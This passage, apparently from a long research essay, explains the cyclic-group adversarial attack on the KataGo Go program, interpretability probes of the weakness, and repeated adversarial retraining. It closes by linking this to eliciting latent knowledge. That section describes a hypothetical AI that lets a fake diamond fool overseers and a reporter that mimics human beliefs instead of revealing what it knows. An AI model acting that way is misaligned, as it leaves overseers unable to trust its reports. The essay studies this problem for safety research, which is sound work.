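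Much of the disagreement is about which measure the word refers to. Ratings measure results against opponents who don't know about the flaw, and by that measure KataGo is far stronger than any human. Measured by its worst case, it was weaker than an ordinary amateur, because it lost to a strategy that a player with a few months' experience could have stopped. People who use KataGo to analyse normal games can mostly rely on the first measure, but judging whether it has learned what makes a group safe requires the second.

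The worst-case comparison isn't quite fair to KataGo, because nobody has tested a human champion in the same way. The adversary trained on about a million games against opponents that could not learn from their losses. A professional who played a million games against such an adversary without being allowed to adapt might also have a consistent weakness. That weakness would probably be subtler than KataGo's, and a professional who lost a large group to this trick once would look for it in the next game.

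## What KataGo gets wrong about a cyclic group

Pelrine annotated the typical game described above for the paper by Wang and colleagues, so readers can compare KataGo's evaluation with what a person would see on the same board. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary played White with 600 visits and won by 83.5 points after 298 moves, according to the game record on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

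### One game, move by move

By move 9, KataGo's forecast already strongly favours Black. That is right by ordinary standards, because a strong human playing Black would also have a large advantage.

At move 20, White starts the group that will serve as bait. The group ends up surrounding a two-by-two block of empty points, which players call a square four. White can't divide this space into two eyes, even by moving first, so the group is dead as long as the black stones around it are safe. A beginner who knows about eyes would call it dead and leave it alone, because Black can capture it later.

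White's other moves are mostly near the edges, which leaves the centre to Black. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helps the trap work. When Black is strong all around, KataGo can ignore several white moves in the area without an obvious loss.

Starting at move 74, White takes more than 100 moves to surround the black stones in the top left from outside. These stones now form an isolated group that bends around the bait and connects back to itself. A beginner can check whether this ring has two eyes and whether it can connect to other black stones. As White closes in, both are becoming impossible. The bait is then no longer safely dead, because the ring may run out of liberties before Black can capture the stones inside it.

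Until move 189, Black can still save the ring and win by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues say that someone who had played for only a few months might find one of the saving moves. KataGo plays elsewhere, and after move 189 the ring can't escape. The other 109 moves do not change the result. The ring is still missing one stone at move 189, so KataGo can misjudge a loop that is only nearly complete.

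KataGo sometimes survives the attack, but this is poor evidence that it recognised the danger. Pelrine examined ten games that the adversary lost, and KataGo had formed a loop or near-loop in all of them. In four, the adversary could have captured the loop at once or on its next turn but did not. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. Those moves were typically also what a player with a large lead would choose to finish the game.

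An early KataGo checkpoint often survived a related trap that beat later, stronger networks. According to Pelrine, this was because it made many defensive moves whenever it was far ahead, whether or not they were needed, much as human beginners do.

### Near certainty until the capture

KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of a game that it loses this way. Its estimate then falls sharply, often just one move before the capture. According to the researchers' summary, KataGo can remain confident for many moves after its position has become hopeless.

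Wang and colleagues measured the error of each forecast as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. A forecast of 50 per cent has an error of $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. If KataGo forecasts a 99 per cent chance of winning and loses, the error is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. In games the adversary won, the average error was unusually high for most of the game and approached the level of self-play games only about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

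In some games, KataGo's forecast swings back and forth. The table shows its forecasts in another game from the researchers' website, in which it played White with 4,096 visits per move. The adversary captured the loop at move 273.

| Move | KataGo's forecast of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |

These swings happened during a ko fight, in which the players take turns capturing a single stone and must make a threat elsewhere before recapturing. KataGo's search probably found the capture of the loop at some moves, while at others the threats and replies pushed it too far ahead. KataGo would then have fallen back on its network's own evaluation, which rated the loop as safe. The adversary's forecasts for the same game changed much more slowly and were less confident.

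### Closing and breaking the loop

KataGo might simply rate any large group that surrounds enemy stones as safe. To test whether the loop itself matters, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones, with the loop closed in one and broken in the other.

The diagram shows how small such a change can be. It is a simplified fragment, not one of the published positions. X marks part of KataGo's ring. The O stones above it are outside the ring, and those below it are inside.

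```
     Loop closed              Loop broken
     a  b  c  d  e            a  b  c  d  e
 4   O  O  O  O  O        4   O  O  O  O  O
 3   O  O  X  X  X        3   O  O  O  X  X
 2   X  X  X  O  O        2   X  X  X  O  O
 1   O  O  O  O  O        1   O  O  O  O  O
```

The stone on c3 is the only difference. When it is an O, the X stones on c2 and d3 touch only diagonally, so they no longer connect directly. They are still one group, because a ring with one break is a chain, and they connect the long way round. The O stones inside still can't get out, because the stones on c3 and d2 also touch only diagonally. A person would hardly notice a difference in the fight.

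The researchers used four pairs of positions:

- In a position they built by hand, swapping the colours of two adjacent stones breaks the loop. The loop is dead in both versions.
- In a position from a game between one of the researchers and KataGo, changing the colour of one stone breaks the loop. Again the loop is dead either way, and the score changes by at most one point.
- In a position based on one of the adversary's games, moving a stone by one point leaves the loop incomplete. Here the loop is alive and KataGo is winning in both versions.
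- The last pair is a control. The loop is already broken, and moving a stone makes no difference to it.

The changes in the first three pairs do not affect which groups are alive or what the best next moves are. Yet in each of the first two pairs, many KataGo checkpoints playing without search evaluate the two versions very differently.

David Wu reports similar experiments in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. He edited many positions that KataGo misjudged so that the surrounding group no longer linked back to itself, while the group inside stayed surrounded. The misjudgement went away, and it made no difference whether most of the surrounding group's liberties were outside it or shared with the group inside.

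In these comparisons, KataGo correctly evaluates a broken ring that is just as large and surrounds the same stones, so neither size nor the surrounded stones alone can explain the error. The error depends on the closed loop, which is not part of the rules of Go.

### The channels at layer 26

Wang and colleagues then looked for where the closed loop makes a difference in the network, which has 40 blocks with 256 channels each. They compared nine checkpoints. The two latest had been trained on cyclic positions and evaluated some of those positions more accurately.

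All the checkpoints had similar activations on a cyclic position up to about layer 11. After that, the latest checkpoint began to diverge from the others, and the difference became large around layers 21 and 22. The extra training apparently changed little in the early layers, so the misjudgement probably arises in later layers.

At layer 26, the difference between the main victim and the latest checkpoint was concentrated in two or three channels, which changed across the entire board. When the researchers kept the network fixed and compared a closed loop with a broken one, the same channels stood out. They also stood out in the hand-built pair of positions and, more faintly, in the pair where the loop was alive. They did not stand out in the control pair, so they were not just responding to any moved stone.

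Wang and colleagues caution that these channels may not be the root cause, because the activations already differ substantially in earlier layers. A channel that changes across the whole board might also reflect the network's overall evaluation rather than anything about loops. That evaluation differs sharply between a closed and a broken loop, and it differs between a checkpoint that misjudges a position and one that judges it better. Any channel that tracks who is winning would therefore stand out in both comparisons. This reading also fits the findings that the sign of the activations depends on whose turn it is and that the difference is fainter when KataGo is winning either way.

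The study also covers only a few hand-picked positions and measures activations without altering them. Activation patching, which Du used to study ladders in Leela Zero, would show whether KataGo's evaluation of a loop depends on these channels.

### Counting the same liberty again

Wu's proposed explanation starts from the small filters in KataGo's network, which mostly pass information from each point to its immediate neighbours. Wu compares this to a game of telephone. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties along the way.

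This method works on any group without a loop. In a loop, information about liberties can travel around and return to the stone where it started. Unless that information includes a record of its path, the method counts the same liberties again.

A toy calculation illustrates the idea. It is not a measurement of what KataGo does. Each stone sends a message to each neighbour, and never sends a message straight back to the stone it came from:

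$$m_{i\to j} = \ell_i + \sum_{k\neq j} m_{k\to i}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the number of liberties touching stone $i$, $m_{i\to j}$ is the message from stone $i$ to its neighbour $j$, and the sum covers the messages $i$ received from its other neighbours. A stone's count is its own liberties plus all the messages it receives. Suppose the group has one liberty, which touches only one stone.

| Passes | Line of eight: stone with the liberty | Ring of eight: stone with the liberty | Ring of eight: every other stone |
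|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

In the line, the messages run off the ends and the count stays at 1. In the ring, one message travels clockwise and another anticlockwise. Every eight passes, both return and together add 2 to the count. For a ring of $n$ stones, the count at the stone with the liberty is $1 + 2\lfloor t/n\rfloor$ after $t$ passes, where the brackets mean rounding down.

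The number of steps in the network limits how far it can overcount. Wu's paper on KataGo describes two rounds of small filters in each block, so a 40-block network has 80 rounds. A ring around a four-by-four area needs 20 stones. If every round passed the messages on, they could travel around the ring four times in each direction, and the network would count a single liberty as 9.

A ring of eight stones keeps the arithmetic simple, but Wu doesn't expect KataGo to fail on one that small. Eight stones around one empty point are just an ordinary eye, which the network encounters constantly and can recognise within a few layers. Wu estimates that large loops that aren't already safe for some other reason occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games. In professional tournaments, a notable case comes up only every few years.

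A correct method would have to track which stones and liberties it had already counted. Wu notes that programmers make the same mistake when they write code to explore a network of connections and forget to mark the places already visited. Such code works correctly unless the connections form a loop. The shortcut gives the right answer in more than 99.9 per cent of games, so training creates little pressure to replace it with a more complicated method.

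The same problem occurs in statistics with belief propagation, an algorithm that combines probabilities by passing messages between linked variables. *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (2024) explains that the algorithm gives exact answers when the links form no loops. When there are loops, the same evidence returns and the algorithm counts it several times, which the paper calls double-counting.

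### How well the explanation holds up

Wu thought this account was over 70 per cent likely to be broadly right, but acknowledged that there was no direct evidence for it. The edited positions support it, and so does KataGo's response to new training data. When its self-play began to include a small share of cyclic positions, its predictions for many of them changed dramatically within two months. That result mainly supports the claim that such positions had been too rare, because it would look much the same if the network made some other kind of mistake about loops.

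A pattern's rarity in training can by itself cause large errors. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* includes a problem in which Black lives by letting White capture some stones and then capturing in return, a pattern called *ishinoshita*. A Go network rated one position in this line 0.99 for White, on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper suggests that the pattern was too uncommon in training. But double-counting, unlike rarity, explains why breaking a loop restores a correct evaluation.

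Wu was commenting on an essay whose author doubted that liberty counting could be the full explanation, because KataGo solves many life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that these successes support the hypothesis, because KataGo handles inside liberties well until the surrounding group closes into a large loop.

A more serious problem for the miscounting explanation is that KataGo's inputs already include liberty counts up to three. Miscounting could explain why KataGo ignores a loop with six liberties, but not why it often remains confident until one move before the capture, when its inputs show that hardly any liberties are left.

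Overcounting eyes may explain this better than overcounting liberties, because a group with two eyes is alive however few liberties it has. If the network counted part of an eye again each time information travelled around the loop, it could evaluate the ring as alive right up to the capture. Wu seems to have considered both explanations. When choosing cyclic positions for KataGo's training, he included sets in which the same group had different numbers of liberties, and others in which it had different numbers of eyes that look false but are real.

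In the Go Magic interview, Wu says a common rule about eyes fails on loops. A false eye looks like an eye, but the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill it. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. This usually means the stones around the eye belong to separate groups, which the opponent can attack one at a time. In a loop, those stones connect through the rest of the loop, so the eye is real. Players call a living group of this kind a two-headed dragon.

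This rule can't explain KataGo's losses by itself, though, because it would make a living loop look dead, whereas KataGo loses by treating a doomed loop as safe. At most, it shows that several shortcuts for judging groups depend on the group having no loop.

The role of the small filters is also uncertain. In the comments on their 2023 summary, Gleave and colleagues report that networks with larger filters had the same problem. They consider this weak evidence because those networks were trained on old KataGo games, where large loops were just as rare. A later Go network built as a transformer, which doesn't depend on passing information between neighbours, was also vulnerable. That network may still double-count, but small filters can't be the only cause of the vulnerability.

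### What measuring the mechanism would involve

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces a comparable mechanism in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Some of the network's channels mark the squares a box will later cross, with separate channels for each direction. Small filters extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Negative values at walls and targets stop the paths from extending further.

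The researchers then tested this account by changing the network. Erasing what 59 of these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 channels that don't store paths. Altering the channels for box movements made the network take a different action, chosen by the researchers, 86.3 per cent of the time. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 puzzle when they strengthened the path-extending filters by a factor of 1.4.

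The Sokoban result makes Wu's hypothesis more plausible because it shows that training can produce a network that passes messages from square to square. To confirm the hypothesis, someone would still have to find the channels in KataGo that carry partial counts, show that the counts grow as they go round a loop, and correct KataGo's evaluation by stopping them. This would be harder than in Sokoban because the Sokoban network reuses the same three layers several times for each move, whereas KataGo has to learn every step of the message passing separately.

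No such study of KataGo seems to have been published. Gleave and colleagues said in 2023 that they planned to investigate the mechanism. The closest work on a Go network is Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, which studies ladders rather than loops. Du mentions researchers who looked at liberty counting but didn't get very far. In the later interview, Wu says people are still not entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

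### A missing concept or a faulty proxy

KataGo might lack the concept of a living group altogether, or it might compute a proxy that matches the concept on ordinary shapes but not on loops.

A proxy is much more likely. KataGo could hardly beat professionals without judging accurately which groups live and die in normal games. Its failures are also systematic. They occur with closed loops, largely disappear when the loop is broken, and appear in the same positions in separately trained programs. A network that had only memorised unrelated patterns would probably fail less consistently.

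The quality of the proxy is less clear. *Go has been un-solved*, an earlier version of the essay Wu commented on, raises two possibilities. KataGo may almost have the right concepts, with one or two faults that extra training could remove, or it may have a huge number of small errors, so that a new adversary could always find another.

Wu's later comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about attempts to fix the weakness, points towards the second possibility, at least for loops. Fights over a loop vary in the loop's size, the size and type of its eyes, the liberties of each group involved and the state of the stones inside. KataGo's self-play covers the same kinds of variation reasonably well in ordinary fights, but too little of what the network learns there carries over to loops. It therefore has to learn many cases separately, including some that people find simple. In *Can Go AIs be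 adversarially robust?* (2024), later adversaries put different shapes inside the loop, all easy for a human to handle.

People use shortcuts too, and Wu notes that a two-headed dragon often fools them at first. But they usually understand it after an explanation and a few examples. A person can fall back on the definition and check whether the opponent could fill every liberty. KataGo's search does something similar, but the network's evaluations guide the search, so it may not look far enough along the line that leads to the capture.

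Experiments could separate these possibilities better than game results can. One experiment would train a probe for "alive" on ordinary groups, using labels from a life-and-death solver, and then apply it to closed and broken loops. If the probe classified a doomed loop as "dead" while the value head forecast a win, the network would have computed the group's status without using it. If breaking the loop changed the probe's output from "alive" to "dead", the network would be computing a proxy. Chen and colleagues similarly used matched positions to test whether a language model could recognise an atari. KataGo's own forecast of who will own each point is an easy place to start, because it already covers every stone in the loop.

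Another experiment would vary the length of the loop. In the toy calculation, 80 passes turn one liberty into 9 in a ring of 20 stones, but only into 5 in a ring of 40, because the messages complete fewer circuits. If double-counting is the cause, an extra liberty should affect KataGo's forecast more in a closed loop than in a broken one, and this gap should shrink as the loop gets longer. Rarity alone would not make longer loops easier for KataGo, and might make them harder, because they are even less common.

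## Attempts to repair the weakness

A person who understands why one loop of stones can die will recognise the danger in a loop of another size, but a network that has only learned a set of examples may not. Each attempt to repair KataGo therefore needs to be tested against both the old adversary and a new one trained to beat the repaired network. The repairs have mostly held up against the old adversary but failed against new ones.

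### Practice positions in KataGo's training

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. As Go players online found other kinds of loop, Wu added those, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. Wu estimates that large loops occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games, so even the first batch increased the number of games with large loops by at least 80 per cent.

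The original adversary soon stopped working. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's May 2023 network, playing without search, beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1 per cent). But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against that network, the adversary won 47 per cent of its games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits.

Some of the same researchers then attacked later networks in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024, revised in January 2025). The December 2023 network had about 3.3 times as much practice with loops as the May 2023 network, and the May 2024 network had 4.7 times as much. The table shows how cyclic adversaries using 600 visits per move did against each network.

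| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained against this network | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained against this and earlier networks | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | The December 2023 adversary | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Retrained against this network | 4,096 | 75% |
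| May 2024 | The same | 65,536 | 56% |

The paper's introduction also gives a win rate of 92 per cent for a retrained adversary, and an appendix gives 91 per cent for the December 2023 adversary, alongside the 65 per cent at 4,096 visits. Neither passage states KataGo's visits for the higher figure. Both higher figures probably come from games in which KataGo searched much less, so they are not comparable with the results in the table.

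The fall to 3 per cent shows how quickly KataGo can learn to stop a particular attack. Wu added positions from the December 2023 adversary's games in February 2024, and that adversary's win rate dropped faster than the original adversary's had after the first repair. Yet the next adversary needed only 293 days of computing on a single graphics processor to find another way to beat KataGo. Including the earlier training it built on, its training used 9 per cent as much computing as that of KataGo's network.

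The two new attacks look different on the board. The December 2023 adversary built almost the same group inside the loop in every game, with stones of both colours cutting each other apart. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the practice positions had closed off most other shapes and pushed the adversary towards a narrow attack that still worked. The 2024 adversary got KataGo to surround a bigger group, which made the loop longer and more oblong.

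Pelrine learned both attacks from the game records and used them against the December 2023 network without a computer's help. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, reports that the narrow attack failed more than 20 times before it worked against KataGo with 512 visits. The attack with the bigger loop worked on the third attempt, against KataGo with 4,096 visits. KataGo had by then trained on loops for a year, but a person could still beat it by enlarging the loop.

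### The gift exploit

One adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to loops. Tseng and colleagues hoped to find a different attack, so they started training from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned the cyclic strategy. The new adversary won 91 per cent of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits.

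The exploit depends on positional superko, the version of the superko rule used in these games. It prevents endless games by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of stones, no matter whose turn it is. The diagram shows a simplified corner, with X as the adversary, playing Black, and O as KataGo. Black's stones belong to a surrounded group that has one eye elsewhere and needs a second to live.

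```
     Before the gift          After Black's capture
     a  b  c  d               a  b  c  d
 3   X  X  O  O           3   X  X  O  O
 2   X  X  O  O           2   X  X  O  O
 1   .  O  .  O           1   .  .  X  O
```

KataGo, playing White, can keep Black's group dead by connecting at c1, but it plays a1 instead. Its two stones now have only one liberty, at c1, and Black captures both by playing there. White could capture the black stone on c1 by playing b1, but superko forbids this because it would exactly recreate the board on the left. If White plays elsewhere and Black fills b1, a1 becomes a second eye and the group lives. Even without superko, the sacrifice would gain KataGo nothing, because recapturing would only restore the starting position.

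In one published game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 per cent by move 24. At move 344 it gave away two stones, and three moves later a large dead group was alive again. KataGo did the same on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko in the current position, but it fails to predict that the rule will matter two or three moves later. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu reports that the network's outputs in these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. Wu's best guess is that the network has generalised too far. The same shape appears fairly often in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless, and the choice of superko rule almost never affects the result.

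Unlike the misjudged loop, this mistake takes only a few moves to punish, so search corrects it more easily. Even a person who didn't know the superko rule would avoid it, because the gift has no purpose. Both weaknesses involve a habit that works in nearly all of KataGo's training games but fails in a rare exception.

After Wu added positions from the gift adversary's games to KataGo's training, the adversary lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network with 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues did not train a new gift adversary against that network, so it is unclear whether KataGo learned the exception itself or only the shapes it trained on.

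### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's practice positions were a tiny part of KataGo's training, and KataGo played them only against itself. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried a heavier dose. They started with the June 2022 network and the original adversary, and repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train KataGo further, with 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
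2. Freeze the improved KataGo and train the adversary further until it wins again or uses up its share of the computing.

In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95 per cent of games against the adversary it was training against when it used 256 visits. It rarely reached 100 per cent, even though the adversary plays Go very badly overall.

The defence did worse in the second test, where the ninth adversary won 59 per cent of its games against the final KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 42 per cent when it used 65,536. Training that adversary and all its predecessors had taken 26 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The defence also made KataGo slightly weaker at normal Go. With 4,096 visits each, the network from before the nine rounds won 66 per cent of its games against the final one.

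Nine rounds might be too few. The nine defences took 282 days of computing on a single processor, while the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as long. Tseng and colleagues argue that a faster way of producing attacks might allow enough rounds to defend against them all.

They also trained two new adversaries that had never played the KataGo versions from the earlier rounds. One won 81 per cent of its games against the final KataGo with 512 visits, but only 4 per cent with 4,096. The other won 91 and 5 per cent respectively. The nine rounds had evidently made some attacks much harder against a KataGo that searches longer.

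The adversary with the 81 per cent win rate started from the same early version as the gift adversary, one that had not yet discovered the cyclic strategy, and still ended up attacking a loop. It gets KataGo to build the loop with bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points and stay connected like a bridge in Hex. The adversary fills the loop's other liberties and then threatens to split a joint. KataGo makes the usual connecting move, which uses up the liberty it needed, and the adversary captures the whole loop next. KataGo could have captured one of several black stones instead.

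### A network without convolutions

Another possible cause is KataGo's convolutional architecture. Its small filters build in the assumptions that nearby points matter most and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. But whether a group forms a loop can depend on stones that are far apart.

Convolutions were a plausible cause because the other programs known to have the weakness, such as ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, used them or probably did. They also fit Wu's double-counting explanation. But in the Go Magic interview, Wu describes adding components to KataGo that collect information from the whole board within a single layer, so that a local decision can take account of a fight in the opposite corner. A summary of the whole board may still not show which stones connect to each other.

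Tseng and colleagues tested the suspicion by replacing the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition. The transformer divides the board into squares of two by two points, and every layer can pass information between any two squares.

The new agent was trained on its own self-play games, not on KataGo's. The researchers began with a four-layer network, then moved to eight layers and finally 16. They trained each larger network first on the smaller networks' games and then on its own. They estimate that the final agent plays at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits and slightly above that level with 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals.

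The transformer lost the other game after misplaying the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner sequence. Early versions of KataGo had the same problem until Wu added positions from that sequence to its training. The transformer's training did not include such positions. Adding them seems to have worked well for KataGo, probably because the Flying Dagger is a particular sequence, whereas loops can take countless forms.

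The transformer also evaluated loops incorrectly. The original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5 per cent of games when the transformer used 512 visits, close to its rate against ELF OpenGo. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78 per cent of games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a cyclic attack, and found it the easiest to beat of the repaired or redesigned agents.

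Tseng and colleagues built a position by hand on an 11 by 11 board, where information has a shorter distance to travel. Black is winning, but the transformer with 512 visits gave White an average winning chance of 79.9 per cent over ten trials. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the loop, its estimate for White fell to 1.7 per cent, correctly favouring Black. Wang and colleagues had found the same sensitivity to a closed loop in KataGo.

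The experiment is good evidence that the weakness doesn't require convolutions. The design could still matter, since a deeper transformer might do better. A small convolutional network trained in the same way became vulnerable to the original adversary while still weaker than the transformer, so the transformer may have been slightly more resistant than a convolutional network of equal strength. In both networks, the weakness appeared early in training and did not fade as they improved.

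Alternating convolutional and transformer blocks in a network may reduce the weakness. Ju, Wu and colleagues tested such a network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025). They chose 24 of the original adversary's games, took positions that already contained a loop, and had the adversary play on from each position 30 times. The attack succeeded in 70.4 per cent of the games against a purely convolutional network and in 23.9 per cent against the mixed one. However, they did not retrain the adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's repaired networks had also resisted the original adversary before losing to a retrained one.

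### Is self-play to blame?

With convolutions ruled out as a necessary cause, Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining one. A program in self-play meets only an opponent with its own strength and blind spots, so it can settle on a way of judging groups that works in games against itself but fails against an opponent who deliberately attacks loops.

This explanation fits the early history well. Separate self-play runs produced the same weakness, and changing the network's design did not remove it. But the comparison by Ju and colleagues counts against self-play as a necessary cause. They trained both of their full-size-board networks on a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional one still failed against most of the attacks. These failures are weaker evidence than a full attack would be, because the games began with the loop already in place and a weaker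 program might lose some of them through ordinary mistakes. However, the network's predictions of who would own each point at the end also contained large errors about the loops themselves.

Loops that matter are also rare in human games, so a network trained on those games has little chance to learn about them. This rarity explains both results more simply than self-play does. Self-play may make such loops even rarer, because a program that misjudges them has no reason to create them.

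During the nine rounds of attack and defence, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against a much weaker opponent that chose its moves differently and kept attacking KataGo's loops of stones. The weakness narrowed but did not disappear. A different opponent alone is evidently not enough to remove it, though each round's adversary mostly repeated one version of the attack, so KataGo never faced many versions at once.

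Tseng and colleagues suggest two alternatives to ordinary self-play. One trains a program against a growing collection of different opponents. The other uses the method behind DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, to seek a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Neither seems to have had a comparable test in Go. Zahavy and colleagues built a team of varied chess agents that did better than AlphaZero on fortress puzzles. This makes the first idea more promising, but the researchers did not train adversaries against the team.

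### Shapes that look alike to people

The nine adversaries in the repeated attacks all captured loops, but they went about it differently:

- The first put a small living group inside the loop and got KataGo to form an eye in the loop itself.
- The second built a very large group inside.
- The fourth to sixth claimed an area first and then let KataGo enter it and cut off the group that would end up inside.
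- The seventh and eighth built a group with one or more kos inside.
- The ninth settled on a small diamond of stones.

To a person, these are variations on one idea, and the defence is usually the same. The group inside the loop has few liberties, so KataGo can capture it before the adversary captures the loop. Tseng and colleagues expect that someone who knows how to stop one version would almost certainly know how to stop them all. This is an expert judgement, and nobody tested beginners on the different versions, but Wu similarly remarked that people usually pick up the idea from a few examples.

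KataGo's later versions beat all the earlier adversaries, but the games from every earlier round were still in the training data, so those wins may reflect memorisation rather than a general defence. Loops from outside the training data are a fairer test, and what KataGo had learned carried over poorly to them. The ninth adversary had never trained against the December 2023 KataGo network, which had been trained differently, using Wu's positions. It still won 66 per cent of its games against that network with 256 visits and 36 per cent with 4,096, so the two training methods had left some of the same weaknesses.

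There are many possible gaps, even counting only four of the differences that Wu lists in the comment on *Beyond the Board*. The loop may have a big eye, a small one or none, and its connections may be loose or solid. The group inside may be dead, unsettled or alive, and the loop may be racing to capture another group, making eyes, or both. That gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations, before counting the loop's size or the groups' liberties. Wu expects any one adversary to find one or two weak cases more or less by chance and then exploit those without looking for the rest. The shape an adversary prefers is therefore weak evidence of how many others would work.

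KataGo learned something from its practice. New attacks became harder to find, some stopped working when KataGo searched longer, and the December 2023 adversary had to keep to a very specific shape. Most plausibly, practice extended KataGo's proxy for a living group to more kinds of loop but did not replace it with the rule people use. If KataGo had learned that rule, it should not have lost again so soon to a bigger loop.

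### KataGo's networks in 2026

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But Wu calls the underlying problem unsolved, because some rare combination of a large loop and an unusual fight can still cause the network to misevaluate a position. The repair is probably sufficient for someone reviewing ordinary games, but it may not be against an opponent who can search for the remaining cases.

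KataGo has also changed its network design, releasing transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, says they are significantly stronger at about the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. No test of cyclic attacks on these networks seems to have been published. Tseng and colleagues' transformer shows that a transformer can be just as vulnerable, but theirs was weaker and had not been trained on loops. The latest KataGo network with a published attack against it dates from May 2024.

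## What the games suggest about translating a model's knowledge

People can tell that KataGo misjudges a loop of stones because they can judge the loop themselves. If a system handled situations too complicated for people to follow, they would need a way to find out what the system had worked out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents this as a central open problem in AI safety. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of that work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. Chess and Go networks are convenient for studying that mapping because the rules determine which judgements are correct.

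### The vault and the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of it is a predictor, a network that receives camera footage and a plan and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI chooses plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. The footage would also look good if a plan replaced the diamond with a convincing fake. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor probably has to represent the swap somewhere in its activations, but people who see only the footage would not find out.

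The proposed remedy is a reporter, an extra output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train it on cases simple enough for them to know the answer. Two very different reporters could do equally well in this training:

- A direct translator finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and converts it into the terms of the question.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted footage.

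When a fake is convincing, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there. If the training labels contain human mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces them.

Translation can be simple even when the model and the person use different terms. The predictor might store what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The translator only has to search the points for the diamond. Similarly, KataGo predicts who will own each point of the board, and averaging this prediction over a group's stones roughly indicates whether the group is alive. Christiano and colleagues worry most about networks whose internal terms match no concept a person would recognise.

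Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to make training favour the direct translator. One is to penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. But a translation also gets more complicated as the predictor's terms move further from human ones, and at some point simulating a person becomes simpler than translating. They found possible failures in the other penalties they considered too, but thought some were worth pursuing.

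### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Translation would be much easier if different learners tended to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposes that they do. Wentworth's essay divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
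- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** a wide variety of learners use approximately the same summaries.

Suppose balls are bouncing around in a box. Tiny uncertainties about their positions grow until nobody can predict where any ball will be, but the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. Any learner that has to predict the box's effect on its surroundings has reason to use those three numbers.

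In replies to comments, Wentworth adds that natural concepts are approximately discrete. A tribe on an equatorial island may have no concept of snow, but two people who do have one should not have slightly different concepts of it. The later essay *The Pragmascope Idea* (2022) makes a more cautious convergence claim, that learners use subsets of the same summaries.

Wentworth applies the hypothesis to the vault in *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK* (2022). If human concepts are natural, people should be able to find them by searching the predictor for natural abstractions. But an efficient predictor may never compute what people ask about. If a screen covers the camera, the predictor can forecast the footage without keeping track of the real diamond. It then has no answer to translate, although people might still work one out from what it has learned about how objects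 move. A game agent can have the same kind of gap. The agent that Hammersborg and Strümke trained on a 4-by-5 board drew almost all its games without clearly representing whether it was in check.

### Material, king safety and loops

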